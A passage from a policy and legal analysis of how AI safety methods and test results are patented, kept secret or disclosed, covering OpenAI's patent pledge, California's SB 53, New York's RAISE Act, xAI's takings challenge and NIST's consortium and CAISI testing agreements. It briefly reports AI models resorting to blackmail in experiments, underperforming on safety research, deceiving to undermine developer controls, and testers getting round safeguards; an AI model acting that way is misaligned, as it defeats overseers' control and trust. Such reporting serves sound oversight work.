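Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025), in *OpenAI's patent pledge*, apply the UK ruling to OpenAI and conclude that the pledge's broad conditions on behaviour and lack of a time limit make it harder to enforce and riskier to rely on. The vagueness of "harm" would count against anyone claiming the pledge was a contractual offer, just as the undefined end of the pandemic did in the Moderna case. In other respects, OpenAI's pledge looks stronger than Moderna's. OpenAI attached no warning that its statement was not a promise. A start-up that adopted a patented method because of the pledge, and kept records to prove it, would also have a better case than Pfizer and BioNTech had.

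If a UK court followed the Moderna ruling, OpenAI could withdraw its pledge at any time but could not sue over what people did while it was in force. MBHB was therefore probably right that OpenAI can rescind the pledge but, at least in the UK, too pessimistic in writing that it would provide no defence. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, and OpenAI has filed most of its patents in the United States. American law also has a doctrine called estoppel, which can prevent a company from going back on a statement that others have reasonably relied on.

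Dennis Crouch, a patent law professor, contrasts OpenAI's pledge with a clearer one from 2005, in which IBM irrevocably promised not to assert 500 specific patents against open-source software. He suspects that OpenAI's pledge is mainly public relations by a company with few patents to give up.

More favourable readings of the pledge rely on OpenAI's incentives. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) said that OpenAI might be preparing for lawsuits from competitors and from patent-assertion entities, firms that make money by suing over patents. A company that expects competitors to sue has good reason not to give up its patents unconditionally, because it can use them to countersue. Countersuing works less well against patent-assertion entities, which usually have no products to sue over. Ghosh adds that breaking the pledge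 would damage OpenAI's credibility. That restraint may weaken, because OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, and PatentVest notes that shareholders may press a listed company to make money from its patents.

Anyone who needs certainty can ask OpenAI for a written licence. Mr Justice Richards thought Moderna's pledge was useful even though Moderna could change its mind, because the pledge showed other manufacturers that the company would probably agree to a contract if they asked.

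### Why patents suit safety methods badly

US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. Calvin and Leung report that the ruling made broad software patents harder to obtain and enforce, as Google, Amazon and Facebook had urged despite owning many software patents. Some AI researchers object on principle to patents on methods they regard as mathematical truths. European law likewise excludes mathematical methods in themselves, but the European Patent Office has published guidance on patenting inventions that use machine learning.

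Lawyers get around these limits by describing specific steps and components. A developer can't patent the idea of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it may be able to patent a particular method of doing so. Competitors are still free to use other methods.

Even a valid patent on a training method is hard to enforce, because a competitor can learn the method from the patent and use it without outsiders being able to tell. If a competitor's chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the competitor may have used the patented method, or it may instead have trained the model on human feedback, added a separate filter or given the model hidden instructions. All of these can produce the same refusal. The proof is in the competitor's training code, which it keeps secret. A court can order the competitor to hand over evidence, but the patent holder first needs grounds for a lawsuit.

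### Four ways to handle one refusal method

Suppose a developer invents a better way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A second model writes thousands of such requests, disguising some as fiction or homework, and pairs each one with a harmless request that looks similar. Training then rewards the main model for refusing the dangerous request and answering the harmless one, so it becomes safer without turning away innocent users.

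If the developer applies for a patent on 1 January 2027, the patent office will normally publish the application around July 2028, and any patent would expire in January 2047. The 18-month wait is three times as long as DeepMind's reported embargo on sensitive papers. The wait can be longer in the United States, where an applicant that doesn't seek patents abroad can ask the office not to publish the application before granting a patent. The developer could also keep the method secret, describe it in a research paper or make a defensive publication, which is a detailed public description intended to stop anyone from patenting it.

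| Choice | What rivals learn | What rivals may use |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | The full method, after about 18 months | Nothing the patent covers without permission, until 2047 |
| Secrecy | That the model refuses well, but not why | Whatever they discover independently |
| Research paper | Whatever the authors include, immediately | Everything in the paper, unless someone has a patent on it |
| Defensive publication | The method and its variations, immediately | The same, with less risk that someone later patents a variation |

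*Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2024) cites an estimate that about half of US patent applications never lead to a patent. If the patent office has already published a failed application, competitors can read the method and use it for free, which is the worst result for a developer that wanted exclusivity.

Papers and defensive publications both create prior art, public knowledge that prevents later patents on the same thing. According to PatentVest, OpenAI published reinforcement learning from human feedback without patenting it, so nobody, including OpenAI, can now patent the basic technique. A defensive publication differs from a paper mainly in covering more variations of a method. A paper may describe only the version that worked best, so a competitor could try to patent the same method for images or speech. Neither kind of publication cancels existing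 patents or prevents someone from patenting a genuine improvement.

Developers can also patent a method and still share it openly, since they can publish a paper the day after filing the application without endangering the patent. Calvin and Leung describe how Google, Microsoft and others built up large patent portfolios while sharing research and code. In the refusal example, rivals would learn the method immediately but still need permission to use it. A pledge like OpenAI's would give them that permission until the developer changed its mind, whereas they would not need the developer's permission if it had published without a patent. A funder can avoid the problem by forbidding patents in its grant terms, and a government can buy a patent and make the invention free to use.

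Patents have one advantage over publication in that the owner can attach conditions to a licence. Calvin and Leung suggest that AI developers could use patent pools, in which companies share their patents, to encourage ethical behaviour. A pool could offer the refusal method free to any developer that agreed to test its models for dangerous abilities. This would work only if developers wanted the patents enough to accept the conditions. A developer that expects nobody to detect infringement can also use the method without joining.

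### What frontier developers have patented

OpenAI and Anthropic apply for few patents. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) cites the data company IFI Claims, which attributed 27 US applications in 2025 to OpenAI and seven to Anthropic, compared with 671 to Google and 585 to Microsoft. IFI Claims found none from xAI or DeepSeek. One of its managers said in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) that some companies file only a few defensive patents or rely more on trade secrets.

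Estimates of OpenAI's total patent holdings vary. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* lists 35 OpenAI filings worldwide as of late 2025, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 1,083 patent families (groups of filings for the same invention) in generative AI alone. PatentVest counted 69 OpenAI families in July 2026. OpenAI filed 49 of these itself and acquired the other 20 with two companies, the chip designer Rain and the database maker Rockset. PatentVest says OpenAI often files the same invention several ways, and estimates that there are 34 to 36 distinct inventions. All these counts miss recent applications because of the 18-month publication delay.

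There is no reliable count of patents on safety methods. PatentVest examined OpenAI's whole portfolio and found no patents on alignment methods, which make a model itself behave as its developers intend. PatentVest relied mostly on the descriptions in the patents, not on the legal claims that define what they protect. It did find several patents and applications for safeguards built around a model:

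- a classifier that flags sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content, which OpenAI trains by repeatedly cleaning the data and retraining
- a tool that removes personal information from text, in which a large model teaches a smaller and cheaper one what to remove
- a check for AI agents that operate a computer, which reads the model's description of its next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous
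- an automatic review of customised chatbots before they appear in OpenAI's store.

Whether OpenAI has patented safety research therefore depends on whether a content filter counts as safety research. PatentVest attributes the pattern to OpenAI patenting what competitors can observe and copy, and either publishing the rest or keeping it secret.

PatentVest found that Anthropic held about 17 patent families but had filed only about one of them itself, for an AI agent that operates software. Anthropic appears to have bought the rest, the oldest of which came from IBM. IFI Claims counted seven Anthropic applications in a single year, which is hard to reconcile with PatentVest's finding of about one, although the two firms may be counting different things. Google's much larger portfolio may well include more safety methods, but there is no comparable review of it.

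### What firms did when patent applications became public

Governments that want patents to reveal more research could require earlier publication. A US reform shows how companies might respond. Before the American Inventors Protection Act took effect in November 2000, the patent office kept applications confidential unless it granted the patent. Afterwards, it generally published them after 18 months, whether or not it granted a patent.

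Boot and Vladimirov compared listed American companies before and after the reform, from 1996 to 2005. The reform halved the period of secrecy in industries where the office typically took three years to grant a patent, but changed little where it took 18 months. Boot and Vladimirov could therefore measure the reform's effect by checking whether companies changed more in industries where patents took longer to grant. They measured cooperation by how often a company's annual report mentioned cooperation relative to competition, and secrecy by how often it mentioned trade secrets relative to patents.

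Companies in the slower industries began to write more about cooperation, and their profits rose. Each 1% increase in delay, or about eight days, was associated with markups about 0.4% higher and operating margins about 0.8% higher. Boot and Vladimirov attribute this to companies being able to see what their rivals were working on and avoid competing head-on. That may prevent duplicated research, but it also means higher prices for customers. The companies' patented inventions also became less original by several measures, including how often later patents cited them.

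The average number of patents didn't change significantly, but companies reacted in opposite ways. Boot and Vladimirov divided them into three groups by how much the stock market had valued new patents in their industry. The top and bottom groups patented more after the reform, while the middle group patented less and appeared to rely more on secrecy. The evidence for greater secrecy is indirect, because it comes mainly from these companies mentioning patents less often.

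Other researchers have found benefits from earlier publication. Boot and Vladimirov describe a study by Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu that compared US patents with European patents on the same inventions. After the reform, the US patents gained citations relative to their European counterparts, which suggests that earlier publication helped knowledge spread.

These results come from ordinary listed companies more than 20 years ago, and frontier AI developers may react differently. If they belong in the top group, Boot and Vladimirov's theory predicts that they would patent more and keep fewer secrets, but OpenAI and Anthropic patent very little. A likely reason, which the theory leaves out, is that a stolen training method is hard to detect. Publishing patent applications earlier would not reveal methods that developers never try to patent.

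## Trade-secret redactions under California's and New York's frontier AI laws

A legislature can order developers to disclose safety information even when they choose secrecy over patents. California passed such a law for frontier developers in 2025, and New York followed. Both laws require developers to publish their safety practices and summaries of their test results, but let them redact trade secrets. Neither law creates a general duty to publish research.

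### What developers must publish, report and keep

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 9449* (2026), replaced the original text with one very close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

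Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

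The main public document is a "frontier AI framework", in which a large developer describes how it assesses and reduces these risks. Its ten topics include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from models used only inside the company. A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report can be part of a system card, the document companies already tend to publish with a model.

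| Duty of a large developer | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describe how it "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics |
| Report on each new model | Summarise risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Same |
| Risks from internal use | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
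| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Unredacted text | Keep for five years | Keep for five years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. The public can't obtain incident reports or internal-use assessments through either state's public-records law. However, both offices must publish anonymised information about incidents every year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

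The right to redact doesn't cover these confidential reports. Martinez sees this as a risk for developers, which often hold business partners' confidential information. Both states limit which officials may read the internal-use reports. California's office must also "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing incident reports to other parts of government, while New York's office may consider them but doesn't have to.

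### One framework, from draft to publication

New York's redaction clause, codified in *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), is almost identical to California's. Both allow developers to make redactions "that are necessary to protect" their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe "the character and justification" of any redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

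Suppose a large developer has a 60-page internal framework that includes results from testing whether its newest model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The document contains the test questions, the score the developer considers dangerous, the model's score, a new technique for drawing out abilities the model doesn't show in ordinary use, and a way the testers found to get around one safeguard.

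The developer first decides how much to put in the public version. The laws require only a description of its approach and a summary of its results, so it can leave out a lot. It must explain any redactions, but it arguably makes none if it writes a short public document from scratch.

If the developer instead publishes the internal document with redactions, it can remove the questions and the safeguard's flaw on grounds of public safety or cybersecurity. It can remove the new technique as a trade secret, provided it has kept the technique confidential and rivals would gain from knowing it. The developer could explain in a note that it removed a testing method because competitors could copy it. Removing the model's score is harder to justify, since the laws specifically require a summary of results, but neither law's redaction clause excludes any category of information.

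Developers keep the unredacted original, and neither state routinely receives it. An earlier version of New York's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, required developers to keep an unredacted copy for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterwards. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, notes that the bill also let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request that copy. The final law drops this right of access but allows the new office to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. It doesn't specify whether those copies would be unredacted.

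In California, an employee might also tell officials what a redaction hides. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they give information to the attorney general or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A developer can't use a contract to stop them. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no provision equivalent to SB 53's.

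Only the state attorney general can sue over an unjustified redaction, so researchers and competitors can only complain about redactions they doubt. The attorney general would have to argue that the redaction was unnecessary and that the developer had therefore failed to publish a compliant document. To prove this, the state would need the unredacted original, which is presumably why the developer has to keep it for five years.

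### Whether developers can hide too much

Hattingh argues that trade-secret law covers so much that these redaction rights could defeat the purpose of disclosure. Such law can protect a model's design, the amount of computing power used to train it, research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a certain ability. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workforce diversity figures.

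Hattingh distinguishes two dangers. A developer might make a weak trade-secret claim to hide something embarrassing, knowing that nobody is likely to challenge it. An honest developer could also withhold information the public needs. If a competitor could reconstruct a new testing procedure from its basic idea, the developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and outsiders could not judge whether the tests were any good.

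The duty to justify redactions partly addresses the problem, because readers at least learn that something is missing and roughly what kind of thing it is. Hattingh, writing before either law was final, described developers as free to redact whatever they considered necessary. The enacted wording is stricter, because a redaction must actually be necessary, and a court can disagree with the developer. But neither law sets a standard for an adequate justification, and the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue without having seen the redacted text. A $1 million penalty is also at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

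Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that redacts a failed test and then writes that its safeguards work has therefore probably broken the law, even if the test was a trade secret.

Officials' access to confidential reports is a weaker answer to concerns about redactions, because neither kind of report lets them check what a developer has redacted from its framework. The reports on internal use are summaries that the developer writes itself, and incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong.

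Security is a good reason to withhold some information, such as the questions in the biological weapons test, but it doesn't justify the trade-secret clause, because both laws list security as a separate ground. Hattingh proposes barring developers from withholding information on trade-secret grounds, though not on security grounds, if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. Hattingh also proposes that developers submit redactions and their reasons to the attorney general, and that the state be able to contest them after hearing the company's side. US rules on hazardous chemicals already work similarly and let members of the public petition for a review. Neither California nor New York adopted these proposals.

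Companies' publications so far suggest that vagueness may matter as much as redaction, since a developer that writes in general terms has little to redact. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The next month, xAI cited this framework as a "high-level, limited disclosure" that revealed no trade secrets in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over a different California law.

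Other developers released system or model cards in 2026, including OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) cites them to argue that disclosing facts about a model is not unduly burdensome. The cards show that developers can report in this format, but not that the reports are complete. If a card covers a risk only briefly, the developer may be protecting a trade secret or may have done little testing. Hattingh's argument therefore identifies a gap in oversight, but readers can't tell from published documents how often companies exploit it.

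### More access for officials in the European Union

The EU's AI Act addresses this gap by giving officials more access. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, including its testing methods and results, and provide it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Officials may ask only for what they strictly need and must protect trade secrets and source code, with exceptions taken from EU trade-secret law, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The Act requires much less disclosure to the public, mainly a summary of the model's training content.

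The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains more detailed commitments. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of finalising it. They also agree to submit a full report on each model by the time they release it, redacted only where national security laws require it. They publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

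Under the code, the AI Office would therefore see both the new testing technique and the safeguard flaw from the earlier example, while Californian officials would normally see neither. But the public might see less under the European rules, because SB 53 requires publication whether or not the developer thinks it would reduce a risk. Europeans also benefit from the American laws, since developers publish the required documents on their websites.

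An official who reads about a better testing technique under these rules still generally can't tell other developers how to use it.

### xAI's argument that forced disclosure takes property

If a state removed the trade-secret exemption, developers could argue that the law violated the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property for this purpose. Forcing a company to publish a trade secret destroys that property, because the information is no longer secret.

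*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that courts apply two tests to decide whether a regulation is a taking. A regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property is automatically a taking. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the regulation upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investments, and how closely the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure of property.

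The outcome of the Monsanto case depended on what the pesticide maker could expect when it gave the Environmental Protection Agency data about its products. The company was entitled to compensation if the agency broke a promise of confidentiality that was in the law when the data was submitted, but not for data submitted after the law had changed to allow disclosure. Musser found only one case in which a court had struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco ingredients, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about which test it failed.

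xAI used this argument against AB 2013, a California law that took effect on the same day as SB 53. AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 kinds of information, including where the data came from, how much there was, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned it. The law exempts certain systems for security, aviation and national defence, but has no exemption for trade secrets.

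xAI argued that rivals who knew its sources would acquire the same data and lose no time in catching up. In its view, disclosure would destroy its right to keep others out and was therefore automatically a taking. xAI also argued that it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, before the bill existed, and that the law unfairly reached back to models released since January 2022. It made separate claims that the law compelled speech and was too vague.

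Supporters of the law reply that it demands very little. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compare the required summary to an ingredient label, since developers don't have to hand over datasets, source code or algorithms. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* argues that this leaves xAI to explain why it can't do the same. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because one company's data sources might be more unusual than another's, and therefore more valuable as a secret.

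In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. According to Musser, xAI had not shown that the required summaries threatened any actual trade secret. The decision therefore left open whether a state could force a developer to publish a trade secret without compensation.

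xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At a hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of its case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not ruled by the end of the hearing, and California can enforce AB 2013 in the meantime.

The judges cited two recent decisions of their own court, the Ninth Circuit. The first, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report information about their prices and lets the state publish trade secrets when this is in the public interest. The court rejected the claim that the law was a taking on its face. A judge who dissented on free speech agreed about the takings claim, because Oregon's trade-secret law had long had a public-interest exception and companies therefore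 could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy. The industry association PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it left drug companies unable ever to bring such a claim.

The second decision, from 9 November 2026, concerned climate disclosure and free speech. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked requirements to report supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risks, according to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026). The ruling may matter more for SB 53 than for AB 2013. A developer could try to compare SB 53's catastrophic-risk assessments to the blocked financial-risk reports, because the assessments require judgement about uncertain future harm. The list of data sources required by AB 2013 is more like an emissions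 figure.

xAI's property argument is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act because both laws let developers redact trade secrets. Hattingh warns that this protection could make later reforms harder. If the first AI laws always put trade secrets ahead of the public interest, developers could reasonably expect future laws to do the same, and a court might then treat stricter disclosure rules as a taking. The confidential reports on internal use may pose a similar problem because both states exempt them from public-records requests, which resembles the promise of secrecy in the Monsanto case.

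Musser suggests that legislators avoid promising permanent secrecy for information that companies submit, and create an arbitration process for companies that want compensation. The Supreme Court accepted such a process in the Monsanto case, and a court is less likely to strike down a disclosure law if trade-secret owners have another way to get compensation.

### How far the laws reach research findings

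In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature recognised that companies do internal research on the effects of their technology and that access to information would increase public trust, but it didn't require companies to publish this research. A result is subject to disclosure only if it is part of something else the law covers, such as a risk assessment, a safeguard described in a framework, or an incident.

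If a developer invents a way to detect deceptive reasoning inside a model and uses it to assess a new model's catastrophic risks, it must summarise the assessment and the result when it releases the model. Readers may learn that the model passed a test for deception, but the developer doesn't have to explain the method well enough for anyone else to use it. If the developer never uses the method in an assessment, or uses it only on a model it keeps in-house, it doesn't have to publish anything about the method. For an in-house model, the state may receive a confidential summary of the risk.

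A developer that finds that a safeguard fails does not have to publish the experiment, but could be penalised for continuing to claim that the safeguard works. Both laws set a high threshold for catastrophic risk, so they mostly do not cover research on smaller harms, such as biased decisions or chatbots that encourage self-harm.

The rules on incidents also exclude many research findings. Deception by a model counts as a critical safety incident only if the model uses it to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic's experiments in which models resorted to blackmail would therefore not qualify. OpenAI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research began with ordinary use by staff, but it probably would not qualify either, because OpenAI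 found no evidence of strategic sabotage. Even if it did qualify, the law would have required only a confidential report to the state, not the detailed account that OpenAI published.

The EU's AI Act has similar limits. It doesn't apply to models developed solely for scientific research, and it generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

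SB 53 includes one measure to support research by others, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts would design it and report by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it.

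## The NIST consortium agreement and the US government's testing agreements

A government can also negotiate disclosure in its contracts with companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, has made two kinds of agreement on AI safety research. One covers a consortium of more than 280 organisations and puts their inventions in the public domain, where anyone may use them for free. The other lets government staff test frontier developers' models, often before release, and share the results with the developer in confidence.

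### What consortium members agreed to in 2023

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 with a notice in the Federal Register (2023). Its members were to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI systems. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST, which put an evaluation copy of the agreement online.

Under clause 5.1, inventions from the consortium's research go into the public domain, and members may not patent them. Contractors, however, may keep title to their inventions, so some of the work could still be patented.

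Under clause 4.5, members may publish their own results only after NIST has published the collective results, so a member that finishes early may have to wait for the others. NIST publishes the collective results after a 30-day check for proprietary information, meaning confidential information that a member brought to the project. Clause 4.6 excludes results about specific models if they raise national-security concerns.

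Members pay $1,000 a year, so even 280 paying members would bring in only $280,000 a year. NIST can't pay members for their work. The consortium can help members divide up research that none would do alone, but they can still free-ride on the others' work.

### How the statute normally divides the results

Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the law on CRADAs, is much more favourable to companies than the consortium's agreement. Suppose a NIST researcher and a developer's employee jointly invent a test for deception in language models. The statute requires the laboratory to offer the developer an exclusive licence in a field agreed on in advance, such as testing commercial chatbots. The government could still use the test, but other developers working in that field would need the licence holder's permission. If the developer's employee invented the test alone, the developer would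 keep title to it and would normally give the government a licence for research and other government purposes.

The laboratory can also keep new results confidential for up to five years, even from people who request them under freedom-of-information law. This applies to results that would have counted as confidential business information if the company had produced them. Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend the period to 30 years for technologies, such as nuclear ones, that may take that long to reach the market. The statute sets no time limit on protecting trade secrets that the company supplies.

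NIST describes similar terms for its ordinary CRADAs. Each side may take title to what its own employees invent, and the partner has the first option on a licence to inventions that NIST's researchers make alone or jointly with the partner's researchers.

| | Default under the statute | Consortium agreement of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint invention with a government researcher | Partner can choose an exclusive licence in an agreed field | Public domain, no patents |
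| Invention by the partner's employee alone | Partner keeps title, and the government normally gets a licence | Public domain, no patents |
| Trade secrets the partner brings | Government may not disclose them | Stay secret |
| New results | Laboratory may protect them for up to 5 years, or 30 in some cases | NIST publishes first, then members may, with an exception for national security |
| Money | May go to the laboratory but not to the partner | Members pay $1,000 a year |

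Because the statute requires laboratories to offer the exclusive licence, consortium members presumably give up that option when they sign. An exclusive licence for one member would shut out the other 280. The statute also allows several partners in a project to hold rights that together amount to an exclusive licence. Here, that would have let all the members use a safety method while everyone else needed permission.

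Even under the default terms, if a laboratory has assigned an invention to a partner or licensed it exclusively, the government can require the partner to license it to someone else in exceptional circumstances. One permitted reason is to meet health or safety needs that the partner isn't reasonably meeting. In theory, this could apply to an AI safety method that a developer refused to license. But the developer could appeal and then go to court, and the power doesn't cover inventions that the partner's employees made on their own.

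### What the public-domain clause leaves out

The consortium's public-domain clause gives other developers more certainty than a patent pledge like OpenAI's, because the inventor can't later withdraw permission. However, the clause covers only what the consortium invents. Information that a member develops privately stays secret, even if the member shares it with the project as proprietary information. For example, a developer with a better test for deception than any its competitors use could leave it out of the consortium's work or show it to NIST in confidence, and the clause would not make the test available to competitors in either case.

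A developer therefore has reason to bring the consortium research that it would be happy to give away and to do its commercially valuable work elsewhere. The consortium can still produce something useful, such as a common way of measuring AI systems, which is worth more to each company if its competitors use it too. Companies that take part can also influence the standard. But the consortium is a poor way to obtain a method that gives its owner a large lead.

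Even when an invention is in the public domain, other developers can't use it until somebody has described it, and clause 4.5 leaves the timing to NIST. The ban on patents doesn't affect findings that nobody could patent, such as the failure of a safeguard. The publication clauses determine whether the public hears about these, and clause 4.6 excludes findings on specific models that raise national-security concerns.

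### The 2026 relaunch

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, dropping the word "safety", and invited new members. The consortium would now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, described the change as part of a continuing trend away from safety.

Some safety research continued after the change of name. One of the six new task groups continues earlier work on chemical and biological security, and others will develop ways to assess AI risks and look for gaps in the science of evaluation. The rest will draft testing standards, write templates for documenting models, and study weaknesses such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information in language models used for intelligence analysis. By 20 October, NIST had replaced most references to AI on its page inviting applications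 with "super intelligence". It asked for expertise in subjects such as "Super Intelligence Metrology" but did not define the term.

Existing members don't have to reapply but must sign an amendment to their agreements. NIST doesn't appear to have published the amended text and promises a template only to qualifying applicants. It made the same promise in the 2023 notice but later posted a copy, so a public version may still appear. Until then, outsiders can't check whether the clauses on patents, publication and national security have changed.

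The consortium's terms may be changing in two ways. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, says that research related to national security will happen in separate groups. NIST alone will decide who joins them, and members will have to follow extra security rules that NIST had not yet written. The 2023 agreement handled such research by excluding certain results, whereas this arrangement would also exclude most members from the work. The summary also describes joining as free, so NIST may have dropped the $1,000 fee, or the summary may be loosely worded.

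The one part of the amendment that NIST has made public restricts what members can say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026) provide a statement that members may use. It says that the member is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science for AI, and that NIST doesn't evaluate or endorse commercial products under the consortium. Members may not say anything more about the consortium in public, and NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against those that do. They may repost material about NIST's AI work only if it originally came from NIST, and must send opinion articles and similar pieces to NIST for clearance.

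The restriction covers a member's statements about the consortium, not its research in general, and agencies have good reason to stop companies from using an agency's name in advertising. But read literally, the restriction would also prevent a member from saying publicly that a task group had ignored a serious risk or weakened a standard under pressure from industry. The public would then learn of the member's objection only if NIST chose to report it.

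### CAISI's agreements with frontier developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, makes the government's agreements on testing models. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release.

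On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson said those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes companies' participation as voluntary, and an executive order of June 2026 also describes a new framework for pre-release access as voluntary.

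NIST doesn't appear to have published the text of any of these agreements. The best official description of their terms is one slide in a presentation from March 2026, in which NIST (2026) listed three things that the memoranda provide:

- privileged access to models before and after release
- confidential sharing of test results, to improve safeguards and testing methods
- a waiver of the company's terms of service, so that CAISI can try to break through a model's safeguards.

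The slide appears to count three agreements with frontier developers, one more than NIST had announced by then, though its wording is ambiguous.

CAISI gets access that few outside researchers could expect. Developers often give it versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, which lets it test directly how much a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, if an attacker got past its refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part. A CAISI-led task force brings together experts from bodies including the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, and passes findings to national-security officials.

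CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The benefits go mainly to the developer, which can fix its safeguards, and to the government. If CAISI finds a weakness in one company's model that also affects competitors' models, the confidentiality terms may determine whether CAISI can warn those competitors. Without the text of the agreements, outsiders can't tell whether a developer can veto publication, how long results stay confidential, or who owns a testing method that CAISI develops using a company's model. Memoranda of understanding are often not legally binding, so it is unclear what CAISI could do if a company withdrew access.

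### What CAISI has published

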